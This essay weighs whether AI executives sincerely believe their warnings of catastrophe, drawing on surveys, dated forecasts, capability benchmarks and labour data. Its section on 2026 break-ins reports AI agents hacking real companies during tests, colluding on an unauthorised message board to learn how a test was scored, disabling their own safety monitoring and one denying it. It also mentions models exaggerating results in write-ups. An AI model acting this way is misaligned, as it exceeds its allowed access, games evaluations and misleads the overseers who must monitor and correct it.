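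Researchers also look much calmer when asked instead what worries them most. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which only 3% named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about other harms. But they fit badly with Alexander's phrase "just as concerned". A researcher who gives a 10% estimate in a survey and does nothing more about it is less concerned than an executive who calls for the whole industry to slow down.

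More recent studies suggest that concern is widespread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds of questions in late 2025. The experts thought 18 of those risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things carried on as usual. However, they counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is a far lower bar than extinction. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

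The individual estimates in the table allow a rough comparison between people inside and outside the companies. Most come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and from Alexander. Irving's and Williams's come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and Nanda's comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

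| Person | Tie to AI companies | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | Runs SpaceX, which owns the former xAI | 10–30% |
| Neel Nanda | Works at Google DeepMind | At least 10% |
| Marcus Williams | Works at OpenAI | 70% within three years, without regulation or a slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | 46% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–50% |
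| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio | University professor | 20% |
| Yann LeCun | Runs an AI company | Below 0.01% |

These people do not all mean the same thing by catastrophe. Irving's figure is for human extinction, while Amodei's, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". People who volunteer a number are also unlikely to be typical. Still, most of the people listed who left their companies give higher figures than those who stayed, whereas they would tend to give lower ones if company money were inflating the estimates. That may be because the most frightened employees are the most likely to leave.

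Alexander's argument holds even if outsiders aren't exactly as worried as executives, provided enough of them are worried to make an executive's estimate of 10% or 20% an ordinary opinion in his field. An ordinary opinion can be explained without a sales motive. The surveys support the claim that such estimates are ordinary, although they can't show that any particular executive believes his own.

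### What the leaders said before they had companies

On 27 October 2013, five people met to argue about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making superintelligence safe. They included Yudkowsky, who worked at MIRI, and Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Alexander cites the 62-page transcript as evidence that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence before he had any job in the technology industry.

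Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI by 2014, but often as a sceptic. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that makes people happy by making them smile and, once it is powerful enough, covers the world with smiley faces instead. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because a machine that could make people smile would already need a detailed understanding of what makes them happy. He also suggested that many AIs that might otherwise end the world would first make some crippling mistake about how the world works, and so would never become a threat. In the summary that MIRI (2014) published with everyone's approval, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, find failures like the smiley-face one implausible.

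Yet Amodei agreed there was a danger. When Yudkowsky said that an error in a system that rewrites itself could distort its purpose, Amodei answered, "Right, clearly." He thought it dangerous for a machine to include people's reactions in its plans, and he proposed limiting how much it remembers so that it would have less opportunity to manipulate them.

The transcript is strong evidence that Amodei did not take up the subject to sell a product, but it does not support Alexander's claim that the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. Amodei became more alarmed later, while AI was improving and his own stake in it was growing, so the timing can't show which of them changed his mind.

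Alexander has better evidence from 2017, when Amodei was an employee of OpenAI. That July, Amodei told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety, on a two-person team with Christiano, and that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate instead of racing. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition, which would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. Amodei's team was arguing for coordinated restraint in private, to colleagues who seem not to have wanted it, nine years before he called for it in public.

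Altman's early statements are blunter. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that such a machine would probably not care much about people either way, but might wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal. In June 2015, while setting up OpenAI, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

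Altman was closer to the business than Amodei had been in 2013. He ran Y Combinator, and within months of the blog post he was planning his own AI laboratory, so a suspicious reader could take the post as preparation for it. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, guesses that Altman meant what he wrote, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and it was not surprising for Altman to hold that view. Musk's warning at MIT was earlier than the post, and came more than a year before OpenAI existed.

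### Whether executives think alarm is good for business

Whether executives expect alarm to help them matters more for judging their sincerity than how warnings affect sales and regulation, which is partly what Alexander's third step is about. Most executives have behaved as if alarm would hurt them. In late 2024 Lovely collected statements about extinction from the heads of the biggest technology companies, and only Musk had said outright that AI could cause it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven.

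The best evidence comes from a private meeting in 2014. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet him and several Facebook researchers, and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. If the industry had been running a scare campaign, one of its richest members probably wouldn't have tried privately to stop it.

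However, leaders who don't warn about AI may still believe it is dangerous. Several sources told Lovely that Larry Page of Google thinks AI could kill everyone but regards superintelligence as the next step in evolution, and has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "sentimental nonsense". Exaggerating the danger would also be a foolish strategy for Microsoft, but it might help a start-up. A new laboratory with nothing to sell needs donors and brilliant recruits, who are easier to attract if they believe the fate of humanity is at stake.

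### Altman's changing tone

A reader of Lovely's article made that accusation against Altman. The reader pointed out that OpenAI began with a mission of safety, and said Altman appeared to have exaggerated the danger to win money and support, then played it down once safety conflicted with profit.

The public record is consistent with this. Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but that November, just before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct and "I think it's going to be great". His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction, and the only downside it names is upheaval in the job market. If he had been using fear of extinction to sell chatbots, he would have had most reason to talk about extinction once he had chatbots to sell, but he talked about it less. That counts against the simplest version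 of the hype theory, but not against the reader's version.

He may also have changed his mind. ChatGPT mostly did what people asked of it, and Lovely allows that this could have reassured him but thinks it should not have. Signing the statement was also compatible with optimism, since a person can think that extinction is unlikely and that preventing it should be a priority. His optimism in 2023 is harder to reconcile with his remark in 2015 that AI would most likely end the world, and if he meant both, his opinion must have changed a great deal in between.

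Amodei's tone also became more optimistic. In October 2024, partly in response to his reputation as a doomer, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how good life with AI could be. Lovely thinks both men came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as their companies grew. A chief executive under such pressure can stop mentioning a 15% risk while still believing in it.

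In September 2026 Altman endorsed Amodei's call for slower development, but by then insiders' warnings had been in the news for days, and staying silent might have hurt him more than agreeing. His public statements have matched his company's needs so closely that they are weak evidence of what he believes.

### People who gave something up

Some researchers have given up a job or money to warn about AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Alexander counts him as a researcher with no affiliation to a major AI company, but this was true only after he resigned. Hinton was 75 and had won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, so he probably gave up less than a younger employee would have.

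Kokotajlo risked more when he quit OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI stopped enforcing such promises after journalists exposed them, but he could not have counted on that.

The most recent case is Jacob Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned publicly and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios, 2026). Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. His post had more than 150 million views within two days (Fortune, 2026), but he could hardly have counted on that fame beforehand.

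These sacrifices show that the people who made them were sincere, but they are evidence about the leaders only where the people who left describe those leaders, as Coxon did. In the post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible when speaking to the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear. At another time, an unnamed employee who had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" told Lovely much the same.

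Coxon accused his former bosses of being frightened and carrying on regardless. He had every reason to be angry with them and could have embarrassed them by saying they were faking, though the charge he made is arguably worse. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call the companies' safety work fake either. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure it was under.

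Others then backed Coxon. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI pursue the aims its designers intend), wrote that Coxon was right about what the staff believed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, so his statement is weaker evidence than Coxon's, but it is hard to see what the company gained from its head of alignment agreeing with a man who had just accused it of recklessness.

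### Building what they call deadly

The strongest evidence against the leaders' sincerity is that they keep building AI. Most people who thought their work had a one in ten chance of killing everyone would stop. The leaders may not believe their warnings, or they may believe them and be behaving terribly. Newport's response in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* is closer to the second explanation. He found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than Coxon's resignation.

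The leaders' own explanation, a third one, is that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so it is better for careful people to build it first. Altman made this argument to Musk in a private email in May 2015, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. He thought it almost impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he wanted somebody other than Google to do it first. Anthropic has called its own existence a similar calculated bet.

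Someone could believe AI is dangerous and still build it if he expects his company to lower the risk. For example, a founder might think the race between existing companies carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. He expects a careful new company to reduce that by four percentage points, because rivals will copy its safety research, and to add two points by speeding up the race. By his estimate the risk falls to 18%, so he founds the company. If the two effects are actually reversed, the risk rises to 22%. Nobody has measured either effect, and the founder estimating them stands to own part of the company.

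The "better us" answer is also the most profitable one. Someone frightened by AI could campaign, advise a government, do safety research at a university or start an AI company. Only the last is likely to make them a billionaire. Critics understandably find it suspicious that the leaders' moral concerns led them to start companies.

AI leaders can all hold a belief that profits them without any of them being dishonest. Of a hundred honest researchers who are equally frightened of AI, ninety might decide that another company would make the race worse, and become professors, campaigners or civil servants. The other ten might decide that a careful company would help, and raise money from investors to start one. Everyone who runs an AI company would then be sincere and hold the belief that made them rich. Their agreement would not be evidence that the belief is true, because the people who rejected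 it went to work somewhere else.

Incentives can also distort a founder's beliefs after the company exists. A founder who decided years ago that his safety work outweighed his part in speeding up AI development ought to check that judgement as the technology changes. For Amodei, finding that he was wrong would put nearly all his wealth at risk, along with the jobs of thousands of people who trusted him. He could avoid that conclusion without lying, by judging the evidence for it a little more harshly than the evidence against it. A leader could guard against this by announcing in advance what results would make him stop, and letting outsiders decide whether those results had occurred.

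The justification depends on the claim that others will build AI anyway, so someone who sincerely accepts it should want everyone to slow down together. Amodei's efforts in 2017 and his public call in 2026 are consistent with this, and suggest that he regards racing as second best to a joint slowdown. But by 2026 he ran one of the leading companies, and those ahead in a race may have other reasons to want it to slow.

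### When both sides are sincere

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. He thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible. Alexander addresses this view only in a parenthesis, where he notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried.

The implied suspicion is reasonable, but LeCun's opinion is much older than his company. He was among the researchers Zuckerberg brought to the meeting with Musk in 2014. He worked for Facebook at the time, so his record is less clean than Amodei's from 2013. But if early statements count in favour of the leaders who give warnings, they should count in favour of LeCun too, and there is no good reason to think he is pretending. Hinton and LeCun are probably both sincere and have comparable expertise, yet at least one of them is badly wrong about the risk.

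Many critics never accused the leaders of lying. In Jacobin, Seymour accepted that Coxon and other insiders meant what they said, but still thought their warnings served the industry. In 2016, Cegłowski had likewise treated the fear of superintelligence as a real obsession. Both think the people giving the warnings are honestly mistaken about what the machines are and can do, so a transcript from 2013 doesn't rebut either of them.

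## Whether the importance of AI has been overstated

Honest insiders can misjudge their own AI systems, as Seymour and Cegłowski suspect. As of December 2026, there is a good deal of evidence about what these systems do, so no one has to judge the insiders' characters to decide whether AI's importance has been overstated.

A person overstates the importance of AI by claiming more than the evidence supported at the time, or more than later events confirmed. Readers can check for this only when a claim has a date and a result that anyone can look up. Much of what executives say can't be checked this way, because no result could prove a claim like "AI will change everything" false.

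Claims about the importance of AI may concern its capabilities, its effect on jobs, wages and output, or the harm it might cause. A leader can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another. For example, a program that proves famous theorems may put nobody out of work, while a mediocre program in charge of a power grid could do terrible damage.

### Predictions with dates

The table lists some of the leaders' best-known forecasts. Musk's come from *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, NDTV, 2024) and *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). Amodei's come from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (Redwood Research), *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2025) and Fortune (2026).

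| Leader | Date | Forecast | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Missed |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI perhaps writing essentially all code in twelve months | Missed, though he said "may" |
| Amodei | May 2025 | AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | Not yet due (May 2030) |
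| Amodei | January 2026 | AI perhaps handling most software work in six to twelve months | Not yet due (January 2027) |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Not yet due, though Musk says it has happened |
| Musk | August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

Every forecast here whose date has passed was wrong, though some were much further off than others. This isn't a fair sample, because journalists repeat bold predictions more than dull ones.

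Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, read Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code as applying only to Anthropic, the most charitable reading, and still judged it wrong seven months later. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines Anthropic added to its shared code, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Amodei had recently told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he narrowed the claim to "many teams". The Redwood post's writer himself puts the chance that AI systems take over the world within ten years at about 20%. He objected because Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk depends on people trusting what it says about AI.

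By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* puts Google's share at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* notes that this figure covers only Google. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 developers between May and July, is a better guide to the whole profession. On average, developers said that agents had written about 47% of their code autonomously. Because they answered in ranges, the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to 112%, so the true share may be nearer 42%.

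Amodei was badly wrong about programmers in general, and eight months after his deadline even Anthropic claimed only that AI wrote "more than 80%" of its code. But before February 2025, that share was in the low single digits. Anyone who dismissed the forecast as a sales pitch and expected the share to stay there would now be much further off about Anthropic than Amodei was.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it helps. Agents make it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, the engineers would be less than twice as productive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median guess was that AI had multiplied their output by four, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Staff can also overstate the share itself. In January 2026 the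 Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny wrote that AI was producing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but the official figure four months later was more than 80%.

Musk has pushed back his date for AI surpassing humans. In April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, although KSL's *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human* reports that he also allowed for 2026. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he expected AI to beat people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. The date slipped by 24 to 36 months over those 29 months, although he also changed what he was predicting. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, twice offered to bet him a million dollars and got no reply.

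On 22 November, Musk announced that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". The forum post *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026) reproduces a news item about the announcement. In the same item, Musk responds to a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software with "Welcome to the singularity".

Other forecasts are too vague to check, so a chief executive can get headlines from them without ever being proved wrong. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta and its rivals would "probably" have an AI that year that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", but nobody agreed on a test for whether an AI had reached that level. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes another of his forecasts, that within a year AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one project.

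### What the systems can do

Some critics also have a poor record of judging what AI can do. Bender and Hanna wrote in 2023 that chatbots were like enormous Magic 8 Balls and could not reason. That comparison is very hard to defend after AI's mathematical results in autumn 2026.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted his method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies seeing. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. In December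 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settled a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

Computers have checked the Navier–Stokes and invariant subspace proofs step by step, so readers do not have to trust either company. These problems are also the successes from a longer list. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. The model solved or made progress on 372, about 9%, which is still remarkable because mathematicians had failed to solve these problems.

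Ordinary paid work is a better test of economic importance. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, but its work was still worse than a professional's on nearly six in ten projects.

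Reliability is also a weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but only 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of the question. These results are hard to reconcile with Musk's announcement of superintelligence.

The leaders' most dramatic predictions depend on AI that can do AI research, because a system able to design a better successor might set off very rapid progress. The evidence that AI can do this research is mixed. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company had earlier given a team of Claude agents and two human researchers the same problem, finding out how well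 a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, the two people closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% for roughly $18,000 of computing, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

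In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI set a harder test by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models exaggerated their results in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues let agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, whose original authors rejected both results.

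AI models do best when somebody has already defined success and a computer can measure it. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to make some training code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, and by April 2026 Claude could make it about 52 times faster. Proofs are similar, since a checker can confirm them. Anthropic admits that large gaps remain in the models' ability to decide which questions are worth asking. An executive who says that AI has become superhuman at many well-defined tasks is right, but the evidence does not yet support the claim that it has replaced researchers.

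### Jobs and growth

The economic claims look much weaker. In May 2025, Amodei described one possible future to Axios in which "cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year" and 20% of people have no job. In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the effect of the stock market boom is included. Most of this gain comes from spending on AI, not from anything AI has done. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

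American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). About ten million more people would have to be out of work for it to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a labour force of roughly 170 million. Goldman also estimates that data center construction jobs are 319,000 above trend, so for now AI may have created more jobs than companies say it has destroyed.

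The layoff count could be too high, because a company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, or too low, because a company that fears bad publicity may not mention AI. The count also leaves out people who were never hired, which matters for Amodei's forecast because it was mainly about the young.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees with his boss about how much AI has affected jobs so far. In July 2026 he wrote that he could see no significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). Unemployment had not risen faster among people whose jobs consist largely of tasks that Claude automates, and he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. But he accepted that hiring of young workers had slowed in the jobs most exposed to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson,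 an economist at Stanford, had found the same weakness in 2025. He now tracks it with Nela Richardson of the payroll company ADP (Lichtenberg 2026, *'It's not going away'*).

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, people may simply do ten times as much of the other 10%. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use leads people to use more of it. In June he again warned of lasting job losses. In September Anthropic published three scenarios for the American job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported them under a headline about the loss of a fifth of office jobs in four years. Scenarios are a reasonable way to plan for something uncertain, but a company can't be held accountable if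 one of them doesn't happen.

Amodei may yet be right, since his forecast runs until 2030 and the first signs of trouble have appeared in the group he identified. He answered the charge of hype by telling Axios that sceptics should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That possibility is a good reason for a government to prepare for mass unemployment, but it is not evidence that it is coming.

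### The break-ins of 2026

The best evidence from 2026 that AI is dangerous does not depend on what any executive believes. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

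A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

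Other companies had the same problem. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation but had accidentally connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

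These cases resemble, on a small scale, Bostrom's machine that does harm without malice in pursuit of its aim. Hundreds of agents attacking a company to find out how a test is marked fit this description quite well. So does a case that OpenAI described in October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring and one of them falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

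The incidents are strong evidence that developers cannot reliably keep their agents within bounds, but only weak evidence that a future system will kill everyone. A sceptic can reasonably attribute much of what happened to bad engineering, since companies trained programs to hack and then failed to contain them. The known damage was limited, and the reports contain no sign that any agent had a plan extending beyond its task. Still, the failures occurred at four of the companies that know most about AI. For someone who already put the chance of extinction at 5%, as the median researcher did under one wording of Grace's survey, the incidents are a reason to raise that estimate somewhat.

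### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the sceptics' most careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, not as a new species or a mind that will soon escape its makers. They do not mean that AI is trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on how slowly inventions spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on the essay, separates four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as code editors. Some people start using the products, and eventually whole organisations change how they work around them. Each stage has its own delays. A program that reads X-rays very well is no use to a hospital until somebody has built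 a dependable product around it, regulators have approved it and the staff have changed how they work. A model's test score is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to take decades.

The American economy of 2026 looks much as skeptics of AI's importance would expect. AI has solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but unemployment is 4.0% and economists disagree about whether productivity has risen at all. JetBrains found that developers in China, Japan and South Korea were about twice as likely as those in Europe to leave more than 80% of their code to agents. Developers in all these places can buy similar tools, so their use of agents evidently depends on their habits and their employers' rules as well as on the models.

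The spread of AI in programming is hard to reconcile with the view that adoption will take decades. AI agents went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in little over a year, and by mid-2026 they were writing close to half of the code covered by a worldwide survey. Decades is too long an estimate unless software is a special case, which it may be, because programmers can install a new tool in minutes and quickly test what it produces.

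Slow adoption also offers less protection against accidents than against job losses. AI cannot replace a hospital's staff until the hospital adopts it, but a single test by a single developer was enough for OpenAI's agents to harm Hugging Face, which had not adopted them. For dangers of this kind, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening the defences of the banks, hospitals and power grids that a misused or faulty system might damage. The break-ins make that advice look better, though they also cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in human control.

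### The argument that extinction is too unlikely to lead the agenda

Other critics accept that superintelligence may be possible but deny that it could easily kill everyone. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 extinction statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that one species wipes out another by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing the environment. In their view, none of these applies to current AI. They argue that a superintelligent machine would have good reason to keep people alive, because people supply AI with its electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without them only if robots ran every mine, factory, ship and power station involved. That would take a long time, and at each major step people could see the danger coming and intervene.

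The physical part of this argument still holds in 2026. Robots have improved, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. But packing car parts is much simpler than running the world's supply of computer chips. Anyone who predicts extinction within a few years has to explain how the machines would keep themselves running afterwards, or why they would act without having worked that out.

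An AI that depended on people would have a reason to keep them alive, but less reason to leave them in control. A farmer depends on his cows and looks after them, but he runs the farm. Existential risk includes the permanent loss of human control, and a machine that needed people to maintain its power stations might still make all the important decisions. Richards and colleagues also concede that a superintelligence might manipulate people into building or deploying things for it. They propose working on today's scams and misinformation, which would help against a clever fraudster but perhaps not against a far cleverer machine.

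They then compare the case for making extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so avoiding it would always take priority. They are right to reject this reasoning, but the case for concern about AI doesn't need an infinite loss. The disagreement is about how likely extinction is, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight.

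Critics who think the importance of AI has been overstated point out that governments spend little on stopping asteroids, although a large one could end humanity. Asteroids of that size hit the Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance of a hit is about one in a million per century. If researchers' median guess of 5% for AI were a thousand times too high, AI would still be 50 times more dangerous than asteroids. The guess may be off by even more, since many of the people who gave it had barely considered the question. But geologists can estimate the asteroid risk by counting craters, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so the comparison is convincing only to someone who already thinks the risk from AI is tiny.

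Richards and colleagues also asked why, if the threat were plausible, researchers did not want to stop all AI research. They suspected that most would refuse to stop, and took this as a sign that the researchers did not really believe in the danger. That was a fair point in 2023, but it is less persuasive now that more than half of the AI researchers in a 2026 survey want to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

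Their conclusion is more modest than their title. They want some research on extinction to continue, and they accept that flawed AI could kill millions, for instance if a government gave it control of nuclear weapons. They object only to ranking extinction by a rogue superintelligence alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The harms recorded in 2026 were break-ins, a privacy breach and fewer job openings for young workers. None of these required a superintelligence, which gives their view some support.

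Their idea of checkpoints has had a partial test. In September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for eleven days and tightened its controls, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). This fits their argument that people will notice problems and stop. But a checkpoint helps only if the people who need to act find out in time, and the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened.

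## Whether warnings of danger work as advertising

A sincere warning can still be good for sales. If a chemist warns customers that her new glue stuck a colleague's hand to a bench, she gives them a reason to be careful with it but also shows them that it is strong. Critics think that talk of extinction does the same for AI, because calling a machine dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Showing that AI leaders believe their warnings doesn't answer this criticism. The useful evidence is what investors, customers and job applicants do after they hear a warning.

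### How a promise attracts money

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology affect its development. A company promises a remarkable machine, and the promise attracts investors, skilled staff and perhaps a government that fears falling behind. Other people see the money and talent, conclude that the promise is credible, and join in. This can be a confidence trick, but the company may also spend the money on building the machine, so that the promise comes true partly because people believed it.

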